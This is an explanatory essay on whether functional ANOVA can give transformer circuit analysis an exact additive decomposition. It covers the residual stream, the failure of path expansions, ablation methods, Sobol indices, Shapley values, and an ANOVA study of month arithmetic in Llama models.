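# Can functional ANOVA give transformer circuit analysis an exact additive decomposition?

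## Why is a transformer's output a sum of block outputs but not a sum of paths?

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It explains a behaviour of a network by attributing it to a small set of internal components and the connections between them. Researchers have applied it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges.

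To credit a transformer's components, an analyst needs a way to divide the output among them. Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance, also known as the Hoeffding or Sobol decomposition) divides a function among its inputs by writing it as the exact sum of a constant, a main effect for each input, and interactions that depend on two or more inputs jointly. A transformer's output is already an exact sum of what its blocks produce, up to a final rescaling. But it is not a sum over all the routes that a signal can take through the network, and any exact decomposition has to account for the difference.

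### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer of a standard transformer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block; "block" here means one of these two, not the pair. Each block computes a new vector from the one it receives and adds the two. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and the vector that a block adds is its write. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. GPT-3, the paper's example of a large model, has 96 layers, so 192 blocks write to the stream.

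An attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head compares a query vector from that position with key vectors from the same and earlier positions. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of value vectors, and multiplies it by an output matrix. In the usual presentation, the block stacks the weighted sums from all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own result to the stream, so a single head can count as a component too.

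An MLP block works on each position separately. In its standard form, it adds W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to the stream, where h is the stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant bias vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Other transformers use smoother functions such as GeLU.

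After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model also normalises the stream vector before each block and again before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division cannot be folded in because the divisor depends on the vector itself.

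### Circuits and ablations

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it in the language model GPT-2 in 2023. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses it as the main example of how to test a circuit. The tester ablates every component outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. For this task, the measure is the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", as a percentage of the same difference in the intact model.

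Ablating a component means replacing its write with a reference value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average write over some set of inputs, and resampling uses its write on a different input, such as a sentence with the same template but three other names. A fourth method derives the replacement from a run with Gaussian noise in the token embeddings. Miller and colleagues regard mean and resampling ablation as more principled, because zeros and noise can push the network far from its usual range of activations. Mean and resampling ablation also remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. Researchers studying residual networks often use identity ablation, which removes a whole layer so that the stream passes through unchanged. For a block that adds its write to the stream, this is the same as zero ablation.

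### The sum that holds

Number the blocks 1 to n in the order in which they run. Let h₀ be the embedding at some position, and let wᵢ be the write of block i there. Each block adds its write and changes nothing else, so after the last block

hₙ = h₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

This is bookkeeping, and it holds however nonlinear the blocks are. Barez and colleagues give the same equation, with a separate entry for the attention and the MLP write of each layer. The logit of a token, leaving normalisation aside, is the dot product of the final stream vector with a fixed vector u for that token. Dot products distribute over sums, so the logit splits as well:

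u·hₙ = u·h₀ + u·w₁ + u·w₂ + … + u·wₙ.

The term u·wᵢ is the direct logit attribution of block i. In the flower sentence, it measures how much a head raises "Mary" over "John" through the unembedding alone.

The final normalisation can make a block's effect on the output very different from its term in the sum. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and a simplified normalisation divides a vector by its length. One block writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). Their sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the divisor is held at 5, the second block's contribution is (0, 0.8). But without that block the stream is (3, 0) and the normalised vector is (1, 0), so the block's actual effect is (−0.4, 0.8). The block lowers the first coordinate, even though it writes only to the second, because it raises the divisor from 3 to 5.

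Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed the direct logit attribution with the recorded divisor. They compared it with the direct effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit when one subtracts the head's output from the final stream and normalises again. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then removed normalisation from the model by replacing the variable divisor with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each step to restore its performance. In the resulting model the discrepancy was zero, as the algebra requires. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the loss (the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text) was only 0.03 to 0.1 above that of the best comparison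 model on one filtered test set.

Normalisation is thus an obstacle that can be removed, and the same experiments provide weak evidence that it is not the main one. Attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation, did not become significantly more accurate in the models without normalisation. Its errors seem to come mostly from elsewhere, and the nonlinear blocks are the obvious candidate.

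The exact sum doesn't show how each block's output was produced. The fifth block, for example, computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of the first four. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, works through what this means for adding a vector v to the stream partway through the network, as people do when they try to steer a model. Every later block then receives a different input and produces a different output, so the final stream does not shift by v or by any simple function of v. The sum is still exact after the intervention, although most of its terms have changed.

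The note also argues that the sum is not specific to networks with residual connections. In a plain chain of layers, the last activation is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. This is a fair objection to the word "linear", but it somewhat understates how much the residual case differs, since every block there has a weight of one and hence a direct term that an analyst can measure.

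In the standard design, every write enters the sum with a weight of one, whatever the input, but some recent models change this. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams in parallel. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) gives an update rule in which each layer has one matrix that mixes the streams, a second that collapses them into a single input for the block, and a third that spreads the block's write back over the streams. The final state is still a sum over writes, but each write is multiplied by all the later mixing matrices. When Peng and colleagues ablated streams in a model of 781 million parameters, they first recorded these matrices and froze them. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design, the Kimi Team's Attention Residuals, in which the input to each layer is a weighted average of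 the embedding and the earlier outputs. A softmax computes the weights from those same vectors, so ablating one write changes the weights on all the others.

### Where the sum over paths goes wrong

A path is a route from the embedding to the output that passes through some blocks and skips the rest. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, since a path can include or skip each block. If the output were a sum with one term per path, a circuit could be a short list of the terms that matter.

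The temptation comes from school algebra. Write layer i as fᵢ(h) = h + gᵢ(h), where gᵢ is the block. Two layers in a row look like a product of brackets, (1 + g₂)(1 + g₁), which multiplies out to 1 + g₁ + g₂ + g₂g₁. As a function of the input x, that reads

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + g₂(g₁(x)).

The network actually computes

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x)).

The "product" of two layers means running one after the other, and this operation obeys only half of the distributive law. A sum on the outside causes no difficulty: the second layer as a whole, applied to any vector, gives the vector plus g₂ of the vector. A sum on the inside is another matter, because g₂(a + b) equals g₂(a) + g₂(b) for all a and b only if g₂ is linear. The true output exceeds the expansion by

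g₂(x + g₁(x)) − g₂(x) − g₂(g₁(x)).

This is the distributivity error of g₂, defined as g₂(a + b) − g₂(a) − g₂(b), where a = x and b = g₁(x).

In a network with a one-dimensional stream, let the input be x = 1, the first block g₁(h) = h, and the second block g₂(h) = h². The first block adds 1 to the stream, making it 2. The second block then adds 2² = 4, so the output is 6. In the expansion, the four terms x, g₁(x), g₂(x) and g₂(g₁(x)) each equal 1, so they sum to 4. The missing 2 is the cross term 2·x·g₁(x), which comes from the second block squaring the sum x + g₁(x).

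No single path owns this 2. It vanishes if either x or g₁(x) is absent from the input to the second block, so it belongs to the two jointly. A constant correction would not repair the expansion either, because the gap changes with the input:

| x | True output | Sum over paths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 420 | 220 | 200 |

The gap grows from about 8% of the output to almost half of it. The expansion is a passable approximation for small signals, but only because a square is nearly flat near zero. This doesn't hold for ReLU. A ReLU neuron that receives 3 from one source and −2 from another outputs 1, but its outputs for the two sources separately are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Dividing both inputs by a million doesn't change the relative error. The expansion also overcounts biases. The bias b₂ of the last MLP block enters the true output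 once, but the expansion includes it once for every path that ends in that block, which is 2¹⁹¹ times in a 96-layer model.

In 2024 an informal online note proposed this multiplication under the name "residual expansion". For a one-layer transformer, it wrote the output as the sum of four terms: the input, the attention block on the input, the MLP on the input, and the MLP on the attention block's output. For deeper models the sum ran over single blocks, pairs, triples and so on. The expansion was attractive because it offered a unified picture of interpretability research, in which each term would be a separate nonlinear function of the input and a circuit would be a sum of a few such terms. Joseph Miller, the first author of the work on faithfulness metrics, at first thought the expansion was equivalent to a familiar way of drawing a transformer as a graph. On a second reading he saw that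 it could not hold because an MLP is not linear, and in the exchange that followed he agreed that attention is not linear either. The note's author accepted the correction and put a warning at the top. Miller's comment also named two descriptions that do hold, the factorized view and the treeified view.

### Two views that do hold

The factorized view follows directly from the exact sum, because the input to any block is the embedding plus the writes of all earlier blocks. An edge runs from the embedding to every block and to the output, and from each block to every later block and to the output. Each edge carries the embedding or one block's write, unchanged. The running example has six edges: three from the input (to g₁, g₂ and the output), two from g₁ and one from g₂. A model with n blocks has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 edges, or 18,721 for the 192 blocks of GPT-3. This view does not require a block's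 output to split the way its input does.

The treeified view separates the paths by duplicating any block that two paths share, until every path from input to output has its own branch. The running example needs two copies of g₁, one that writes directly to the output and one that writes to g₂. The tree still computes 6, because g₂ still receives x + g₁(x). But the tree is not a sum over paths, because it adds x and g₁(x) inside g₂, before the nonlinearity acts, whereas a sum over paths would combine the paths only at the output.

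Both views allow finer ablations than the plain network, and Miller and colleagues distinguish three levels. Node ablation replaces a component's write everywhere it goes. Setting g₁ to zero this way lowers the running example's output from 6 to 2. Edge ablation replaces the write to only one destination. If the write of g₁ stays in the final sum but is removed from the input to g₂, the output is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Branch ablation acts on whole paths in the tree. Causal scrubbing, a rigorous test of circuits that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on it. Miller and colleagues leave branch ablation out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192 blocks.

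Branch ablation also makes it plain that the tree is not a sum. Two branches of the running example pass through g₂, one directly from x and one by way of g₁. Cut the first, and g₂ receives 1 where it used to receive 2, so its write drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Cut the second and keep the first, and the loss is again 3. Cut both, and g₂ receives nothing and writes nothing, a loss of 4. The separate losses come to 6, which exceeds the joint loss by 2, the distributivity error once more. (Möbius terms, which apply inclusion and exclusion to sets of active components, give discrepancies of this kind an entry of their own.)

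Veit, Wilber and Belongie had earlier drawn a similar tree for image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), and called it the unraveled view. Their equation for three blocks is correct because it keeps the nesting, with the third block acting on everything before it at once. They concluded from their experiments that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many networks that do not strongly depend on one another.

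"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" bases its claim on deletion experiments. Deleting a single module from a trained 110-layer network (54 modules), so that the stream passed through unchanged, made no noticeable difference to the error, except at the few modules that downsample the image. The same operation reduced VGG, a network without residual connections, to chance performance. Deleting 10 of the 54 modules leaves 2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip), and the error was still around 0.2. These results concern robustness, and classification error is a coarse measure that can stay flat while the quantities inside the network change a good deal. Unlike the members of a real ensemble, two paths that share a block influence each other, because removing one may change what the block computes from the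 remaining input.

Gradients, however, do sum exactly over paths, because the derivative of a block at a given point is a linear map, and linear maps distribute over addition. In the running example at x = 1, the first block has slope 1 and the second has slope 4 at its input, h = 2. The four paths therefore contribute 1, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to the output's derivative of 10. Veit and colleagues also measured the gradient along individual paths during training and found that most of it comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

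### When multiplying out is legitimate

If every block is linear, the output is a sum over paths, just as the gradient is. Elhage and colleagues made the blocks linear in two steps. First, they studied small attention-only transformers, which have no MLP blocks, and left biases and normalisation out of the equations. Second, they asked the reader to imagine running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and using those recorded patterns on the second. Each head is then a fixed linear map that mixes positions according to the recorded weights and multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

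Let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. For head h, let Aₕ be the recorded pattern and Mₕ the product of its value and output matrices. A one-layer model then multiplies out to

Id ⊗ UE + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ (U Mₕ E),

where the factor to the left of ⊗ acts across positions, the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position, and Id leaves the positions alone. The first term is the direct path. It can express only which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head, which copies or transforms information from an earlier token. A second layer adds a term for every pair of heads with one from each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, with pattern Aₖ Aₕ and matrix Mₖ Mₕ, where k is the later head. Their models typically have 12 heads per layer, so the two-layer expansion has 1 +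 24 + 144 = 169 terms, and these do add up to the logits.

Elhage and colleagues also tested which terms matter. They ran the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, each time putting the previous run's head outputs into the residual stream, which limits how many heads a path can pass through. The change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the longer paths. In their two-layer model, the 144 pairs of heads had a small effect, and single heads, chiefly those in the second layer, were most worth studying. They expected that pairs might matter more in larger models.

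In the running example, the second block computes a square, h·h. Freezing one factor at its value from a first run, 2, turns the block into the linear map 2h. The four paths then sum to the correct output, 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. But the recorded 2 is itself x + g₁(x), so the interaction between x and g₁(x) is now hidden in the coefficient.

In a transformer, freezing the attention patterns can hide most of the mechanism. The induction head, the best-known finding in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", searches the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. It relies on a head in the previous layer that writes, at each position, information about the token just before. That information enters the induction head's keys and so determines where it attends. An expansion with frozen patterns shows that the induction head attended to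 the right place, but not the earlier head's part in this. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore expands the attention scores separately. This is valid because a score is the product of a query and a key, each linear in the stream once the earlier patterns are fixed. The expansion cannot continue through the softmax, because every attention weight depends on all the scores through a common denominator. The pattern for a + b cannot be the sum of the patterns for a and b, since each of those already has weights that sum to one.

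Normalisation can be treated the same way as attention, by recording the divisor and using it as a constant factor on every path through that point. But as Elhage and colleagues note, paths through different sets of layers then have different factors, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

MLP blocks, which by Elhage and colleagues' count hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are harder to decompose than attention because the GeLU function rules out the linearisation used there. In a one-layer model, the GeLU step is the only obstacle. The input to each neuron, before the activation function, splits exactly into a term for the current token and a term for each head, and the neuron's output acts on the logits through a fixed linear map. In a deeper model, the neuron's output also becomes part of the input to the next MLP block, so the analyst has to work out how one nonlinear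 block affects another. Jet expansions and frozen linear graphs are later attempts to write sums over paths through such blocks, and they too have to include this interaction somewhere in the sum.

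## How does functional ANOVA split a function when its inputs are independent?

When the second block of the running example squared x + g₁(x), the output gained a cross term that belonged to both parts jointly. Functional ANOVA has a separate entry for every such joint contribution. It applies to a function f of inputs X₁, …, X_d that vary at random according to a known distribution. For each subset S of the inputs there is one term f_S, which depends on the inputs in S and on nothing else:

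f(X) = Σ_S f_S(X_S).

The empty subset gives the constant, each single input gives a main effect, and each larger subset gives an interaction. A function of d inputs therefore has 2ᵈ terms, or eight for three inputs. The function must be square-integrable, meaning its square has a finite average. In the classical version, the inputs must also be independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others.

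### Adding up is easy

Any function has an exact decomposition of this form in which the term for all d inputs together is f itself and every other term is zero, but this decomposition gives the analyst no information. There are infinitely many other exact decompositions, because one can move a main effect into an interaction that contains the same input. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) points out that such a move does not change the model's predictions.

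Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, illustrate the problem with the logical operations AND and OR on two inputs that are each 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. They look like two different kinds of interaction. But let Z be +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree. Then

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) − 0.25Z,

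OR = 0.75 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) + 0.25Z.

The main effects are identical, and the interactions differ only in sign. An analyst who stored AND as one interaction table would report no main effects, even though switching either input from 0 to 1 raises the average output by 0.5.

The same thing happens with continuous inputs. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction. It can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to have only an interaction and a constant. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second. Both forms are exact, so we can't use exactness to choose between them.

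### The condition that fixes the terms

Functional ANOVA adds the requirement that every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. Sobol′ (2001) defines the decomposition this way in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, for inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The requirement leaves only one possible set of terms. Suppose some set of terms satisfies it. Hold the inputs in S fixed and average f over all the others. Any term that involves an input outside S averages to zero, while the terms that involve only inputs in S are unaffected. Hence

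E[f | X_S] = Σ_{T⊆S} f_T(X_T),

where the left side is the average of f given the inputs in S. With S empty, this says that the constant is the overall mean of f. With a single input, it says that the main effect is the average of f given that input, minus the constant. For two inputs, it gives

f₁₂ = E[f | X₁, X₂] − E[f | X₁] − E[f | X₂] + E[f].

The signs alternate in the same way for larger subsets, and the general formula is

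f_S(X_S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} E[f | X_T],

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right side contains only f and the distribution of the inputs, so nobody has any freedom left in choosing the terms. Independence matters in the averaging step, because it ensures that fixing the inputs in S doesn't change how the others vary.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) describes the procedure for a table that holds the value of f at every combination of input levels. The procedure starts with the grand mean. To get the main effect of an input, one subtracts the grand mean from every entry and averages what remains at each level of that input. For a pair, one subtracts the grand mean and both main effects before averaging. In general, the effect of a subset of inputs includes only what its smaller subsets don't account for.

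One can also start from any exact sum and convert it into the functional ANOVA decomposition. Lengerich and colleagues do this for models built from decision trees, whose terms are tables of numbers. Their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from an interaction table and adds it to the matching main effect. It then moves the average of each main effect into the constant. These steps leave the model's predictions unchanged. On several real datasets, the effects before and after the conversion differed widely, and some contradicted each other.

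The condition refers to averages, so the terms depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on f. Even for f = x₁ + x₂, if the mean of x₁ moves from 0 to μ, the constant changes from 0 to μ and the main effect of x₁ changes from x₁ to x₁ − μ (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025, *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*).

### The square of a sum

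Let f = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, which have mean 0 and variance 1. Expanding the square gives x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The averages of the three parts are 1, 1 and 0, so the constant is 2. If x₁ is known, the average of f over x₂ is x₁² + 1. Subtracting the constant leaves x₁² − 1 as the main effect of x₁, and by symmetry the main effect of x₂ is x₂² − 1. The interaction is whatever remains:

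(x₁ + x₂)² − 2 − (x₁² − 1) − (x₂² − 1) = 2x₁x₂.

At x₁ = 3, x₂ = −1, for instance, the function equals 4, which is the sum of the constant (2), the main effects (8 and 0), and the interaction (−6).

The interaction here equals the distributivity error of the square, but only because both inputs have mean zero. If both had mean 1, the distributivity error would still be 2x₁x₂, but the interaction would be 2(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). They differ because the distributivity error isolates each input by setting the other to zero, whereas functional ANOVA averages over the other.

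### Orthogonal terms and shares of the variance

Two terms are orthogonal if their product averages to zero. Under independence, this holds for every pair of different terms f_S and f_T, and the proof takes one step. Since the subsets differ, one of them, say S, contains an input that the other lacks. Average the product over that input first, holding everything else fixed. The factor f_T does not depend on the input, so it acts as a constant, and f_S averages to zero by the defining condition. In the example, the product of x₁² − 1 and 2x₁x₂ vanishes as soon as one averages over x₂. (When inputs depend on one another, averaging over one of them with the rest held fixed no longer works this way, and some terms may overlap.)

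Orthogonality turns the sum of terms into a sum of variances. Subtract the constant from f, square both sides and take the average. All the cross products disappear, and the variance of f equals the sum of the variances of its terms. Each term's fraction of the total is its Sobol index. For (x₁ + x₂)², the result is:

| Term | Formula | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | x₁² − 1 | 2 | 25% |
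| Main effect of x₂ | x₂² − 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Interaction | 2x₁x₂ | 4 | 50% |
| Whole function | (x₁ + x₂)² | 8 | 100% |

Two indices usually summarise the role of a single input. The first-order index counts only the input's main effect, which is 25% for x₁, and equals the share of the variance that one can predict from that input alone. The total index counts every term in which the input appears, which is 75% for x₁, and equals the share that remains unpredictable when one knows every other input. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) recommends using the gap between the two as a measure of interaction, with a small gap meaning that the input interacts little with the others.

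Sobol′ illustrates the indices with a product of eight factors, each depending on one input. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The first-order index is 0.329 for each of the two important inputs and 0.021 for each of the rest. The interaction between the important pair has an index of 0.110, and no interaction among three inputs exceeds 0.002. Sobol′ also proves that dropping higher-order terms gives a mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, exactly equal to the sum of their indices. In his example, keeping only the constant, the main effects and the pairs reduces the decomposition from 256 terms to 37, with an error of about 2%. A short list of terms would also be useful in circuit analysis, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. The higher orders are small here because six of the factors barely vary.

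He also showed that freezing an input at a fixed value, which is close to what an ablation does to a component, gives an error at least as large as the input's total index. If the fixed value is chosen at random, the error averages twice the total index. For (x₁ + x₂)², freezing x₂ at a random value gives an average error of 150% of the variance, which is worse than ignoring both inputs and always predicting 2. Freezing x₂ at its mean, 0, gives an error of 87.5%. Only the conditional average x₁² + 1 reaches the minimum of 75%. Functional ANOVA averages the output, which is different from plugging in an average input when the function is nonlinear.

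### Who contributed what

Analysis of variance began with tables of experimental results, a form that Mase and colleagues trace to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923. The version for functions of random variables is usually named after Wassily Hoeffding. His 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied U-statistics, which are estimates that average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. One example is Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations. Hoeffding derived the variance of U-statistics and showed that, under mild conditions, they follow a normal distribution in large samples. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Hoeffding decomposition* gives the alternating-sign formula for this setting and uses it to derive the normal limit, applying the central limit theorem to the main effects, which form a sum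 of independent variables.

Ilya Sobol′ arrived at the decomposition through numerical integration, in a 1969 book, and called it a decomposition into summands of different dimensions. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he combined it with a Monte Carlo algorithm that estimates the influence of any group of inputs from random samples. He later described the indices as more or less evident and the algorithm as the main advance, since it needs only values of f. To estimate an input's total index, one evaluates f at pairs of random points that differ only in that input and takes half the average squared difference. Efron and Stein also used the decomposition in 1981 to study the jackknife, which estimates the error of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time.

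Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied how to estimate such terms from data. He approximated an unknown function by a sum of terms with at most k inputs each and fitted them with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. With n observations and terms of smoothness p, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−p/(2p+k)), which depends on the size of the largest interaction, k, but not on the total number of inputs. For p = 2, the rate is n^(−2/5) with main effects alone and n^(−1/3) with pairs, compared with n^(−1/7) for a single unrestricted term in ten inputs. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the classical theorem to both Hoeffding and Stone. They also trace to Stone's work the weaker form of orthogonality that later authors used for dependent inputs.

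### Dividing interactions among their members

Analysts often want one number per input, so they have to decide how to count the interactions. First-order indices leave interactions out, while total indices count each interaction once for every input involved. In the example, the two first-order indices add up to 50% and the two total indices to 150%. Song, Nelson and Staum write in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that Art Owen proposed a measure based on the Shapley value because of this failure to add up to 100%.

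The Shapley value, from game theory, divides what a team produces among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds on joining the team, averaged over every possible joining order. Owen treated the inputs as the members and the share of variance a group explains as what that group produces. In the example, x₁ adds 25% if it joins first and 75% if it joins after x₂, so its Shapley value is 50%.

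Shapley values are easier to compute when inputs are independent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state that, under independence, an input's Shapley value is the sum of the variances of all terms that contain it, each divided by the number of inputs in the term. This splits each interaction's variance equally among its inputs. For x₁ this gives 25% plus half of 50%, or 50%. The Shapley value therefore lies between the first-order and total indices, but Lamboni (2026) notes in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that this can fail when inputs are dependent.

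The same division works at a single point if we divide the terms themselves instead of their variances. Ferrere and colleagues explain that each input then receives its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = −1, the interaction of −6 splits into −3 and −3. The first input gets 8 − 3 = 5 and the second gets 0 − 3 = −3. Together with the constant of 2, they add up to 4, the function's value at that point.

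This is another exact sum, with only d + 1 entries where the full decomposition has 2ᵈ, but it doesn't show the interactions separately. For example, the variance-based Shapley values of (x₁ + x₂)² are 50% and 50%, the same as those of x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. An analyst often wants to know whether two components of a circuit work together, and can't learn that from these values.

### A language model with independent inputs

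Words in natural text depend on one another, but an experimenter who writes the prompts can vary them independently. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences about the length of a conference. For example, a conference lasts from January 13 to March 13, which is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date that the model must supply. If the three given months are A, B and C, the model has to infer the gap B − A and add it to C, which gives July in this example. The prompts cover every combination of the twelve possible values for each month, with equal weight on all 12³ = 1,728 prompts, so A, B and C are independent.

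Arora and colleagues split the residual stream at the last token, after each layer (attention and MLP together). The stream is a vector, so they applied the formula to each coordinate separately, which gave a mean, three main effects, the pair terms AB, BC and CA, and the triple term ABC. They repeated the analysis with ten combinations of name, noun and date in the sentence, and with weekdays, musical notes and hours in place of months. They tested seven models of 3 to 24 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They ran the hours task only on the two Llama models, because the others break numbers into single digits.

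The main results are for months in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. On prompts with three different months, the unmodified model ranked the correct answer first in 62.2% of cases and in its top three in 85.4%. In the middle layers, the AB term depended mostly on the gap between the two months and much less on which months they were. Its share of the variance peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18. Around the same layers, ABC's share rose sharply, and ABC came to depend mostly on the correct answer.

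To find out which terms the model uses, Arora and colleagues subtracted one term from the stream at a given layer and ran the remaining layers. Removing AB did the most damage at layers 15 to 17, and removing ABC did the most after layer 17. Removing BC or CA made almost no difference to top-three accuracy, although these terms also depended strongly on the gaps between their months. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the mean and one term. The mean plus AB preserved accuracy until about layer 17. After that, the mean plus ABC did better than the unmodified model, perhaps because the other interactions interfere with the answer in the last layers.

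The two terms are also causally linked. When Arora and colleagues removed AB at layer 15 and recomputed the decomposition in later layers, ABC no longer rose at layer 18. Replacing the average AB vector for one gap with the average for a longer gap also pushed the model's answer towards a correspondingly later month. In all seven models, AB mattered earlier in the network than ABC, though in the Gemma models the change was spread over several layers.

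Three control tasks help to interpret the pair terms. One replaced the months with fruits. The other two kept the months, but one asked only for the month after C and the other only for the second item in a list. ABC stayed close to zero in all three. In the two controls with months, the pair terms still followed the gaps, though they made up only a small share of the variance. So a pair term can have a clear structure just because months occur together in the prompt. The decomposition alone doesn't show which of AB, BC and CA the model relied on. Interventions showed that it relied on only one of them.

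At layer 15, the AB vector had an average length of 7.4 when A and B were the same month, and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise. Arora and colleagues therefore computed the terms on the full grid but left prompts that repeat a month out of the main results. The terms are orthogonal on the full grid but not on the remaining 1,320 prompts, so the variance shares in the main results need not add up to exactly one. In their appendices, they include the repeated months and find the same sequence.

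The size of ABC in the late layers is also partly due to the choice of input variables. When A and B are fixed and C runs through all twelve months, the correct answer does too. Any vector that depends only on the answer therefore has the same average for every A and B, and the same holds for the other pairs. Its main effects and pair terms are all zero, so all its variation is in ABC. If the answer itself were the input variable, the same vector would be a main effect. A third-order interaction need not be complicated, because its order describes how the vector relates to the chosen inputs.

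These inputs are parts of the prompt, so the terms do not show which block contributed what. AB at layer 15 is the part of the stream that depends jointly on the first two months, whichever heads and MLPs wrote it. The formula for the terms is linear in f and the stream is a sum of writes, so the AB term of the stream is exactly the sum of the AB terms of the embedding and of every write so far. Computing these separately would show how much each block directly adds to AB, but not how later blocks use it. To show that, the writes themselves would have to be the inputs. An experimenter cannot simply run them through a full grid, as one can with months, because the network computes each write from the earlier ones.

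## Does switching blocks on and off give an exact sum?

Functional ANOVA needs a list of inputs, and a network's blocks can supply one in two ways. An analyst can treat the output as a function of the blocks' writes, as if each write could have any value, but this leaves almost nothing to decompose. Interactions appear if the analyst instead uses a switch for each block as the inputs and lets all later blocks recompute their writes whenever a switch changes. The formulas below hold for attention blocks, MLP blocks and whole transformer layers, so "block" here means whichever of these the analyst switches.

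### Writes as inputs

If we again ignore normalisation, a token's logit as a function of the writes is u·h₀ + u·w₁ + … + u·wₙ, and no term depends on more than one write. If the writes varied independently, functional ANOVA would return a constant, a main effect for each block (u·wᵢ minus its average) and zero for every interaction. An analyst who already has the direct logit attributions would learn nothing new from this. The final normalisation could add interactions because its divisor depends on all the writes together, but the nonlinear blocks could not, because they are not part of this function.

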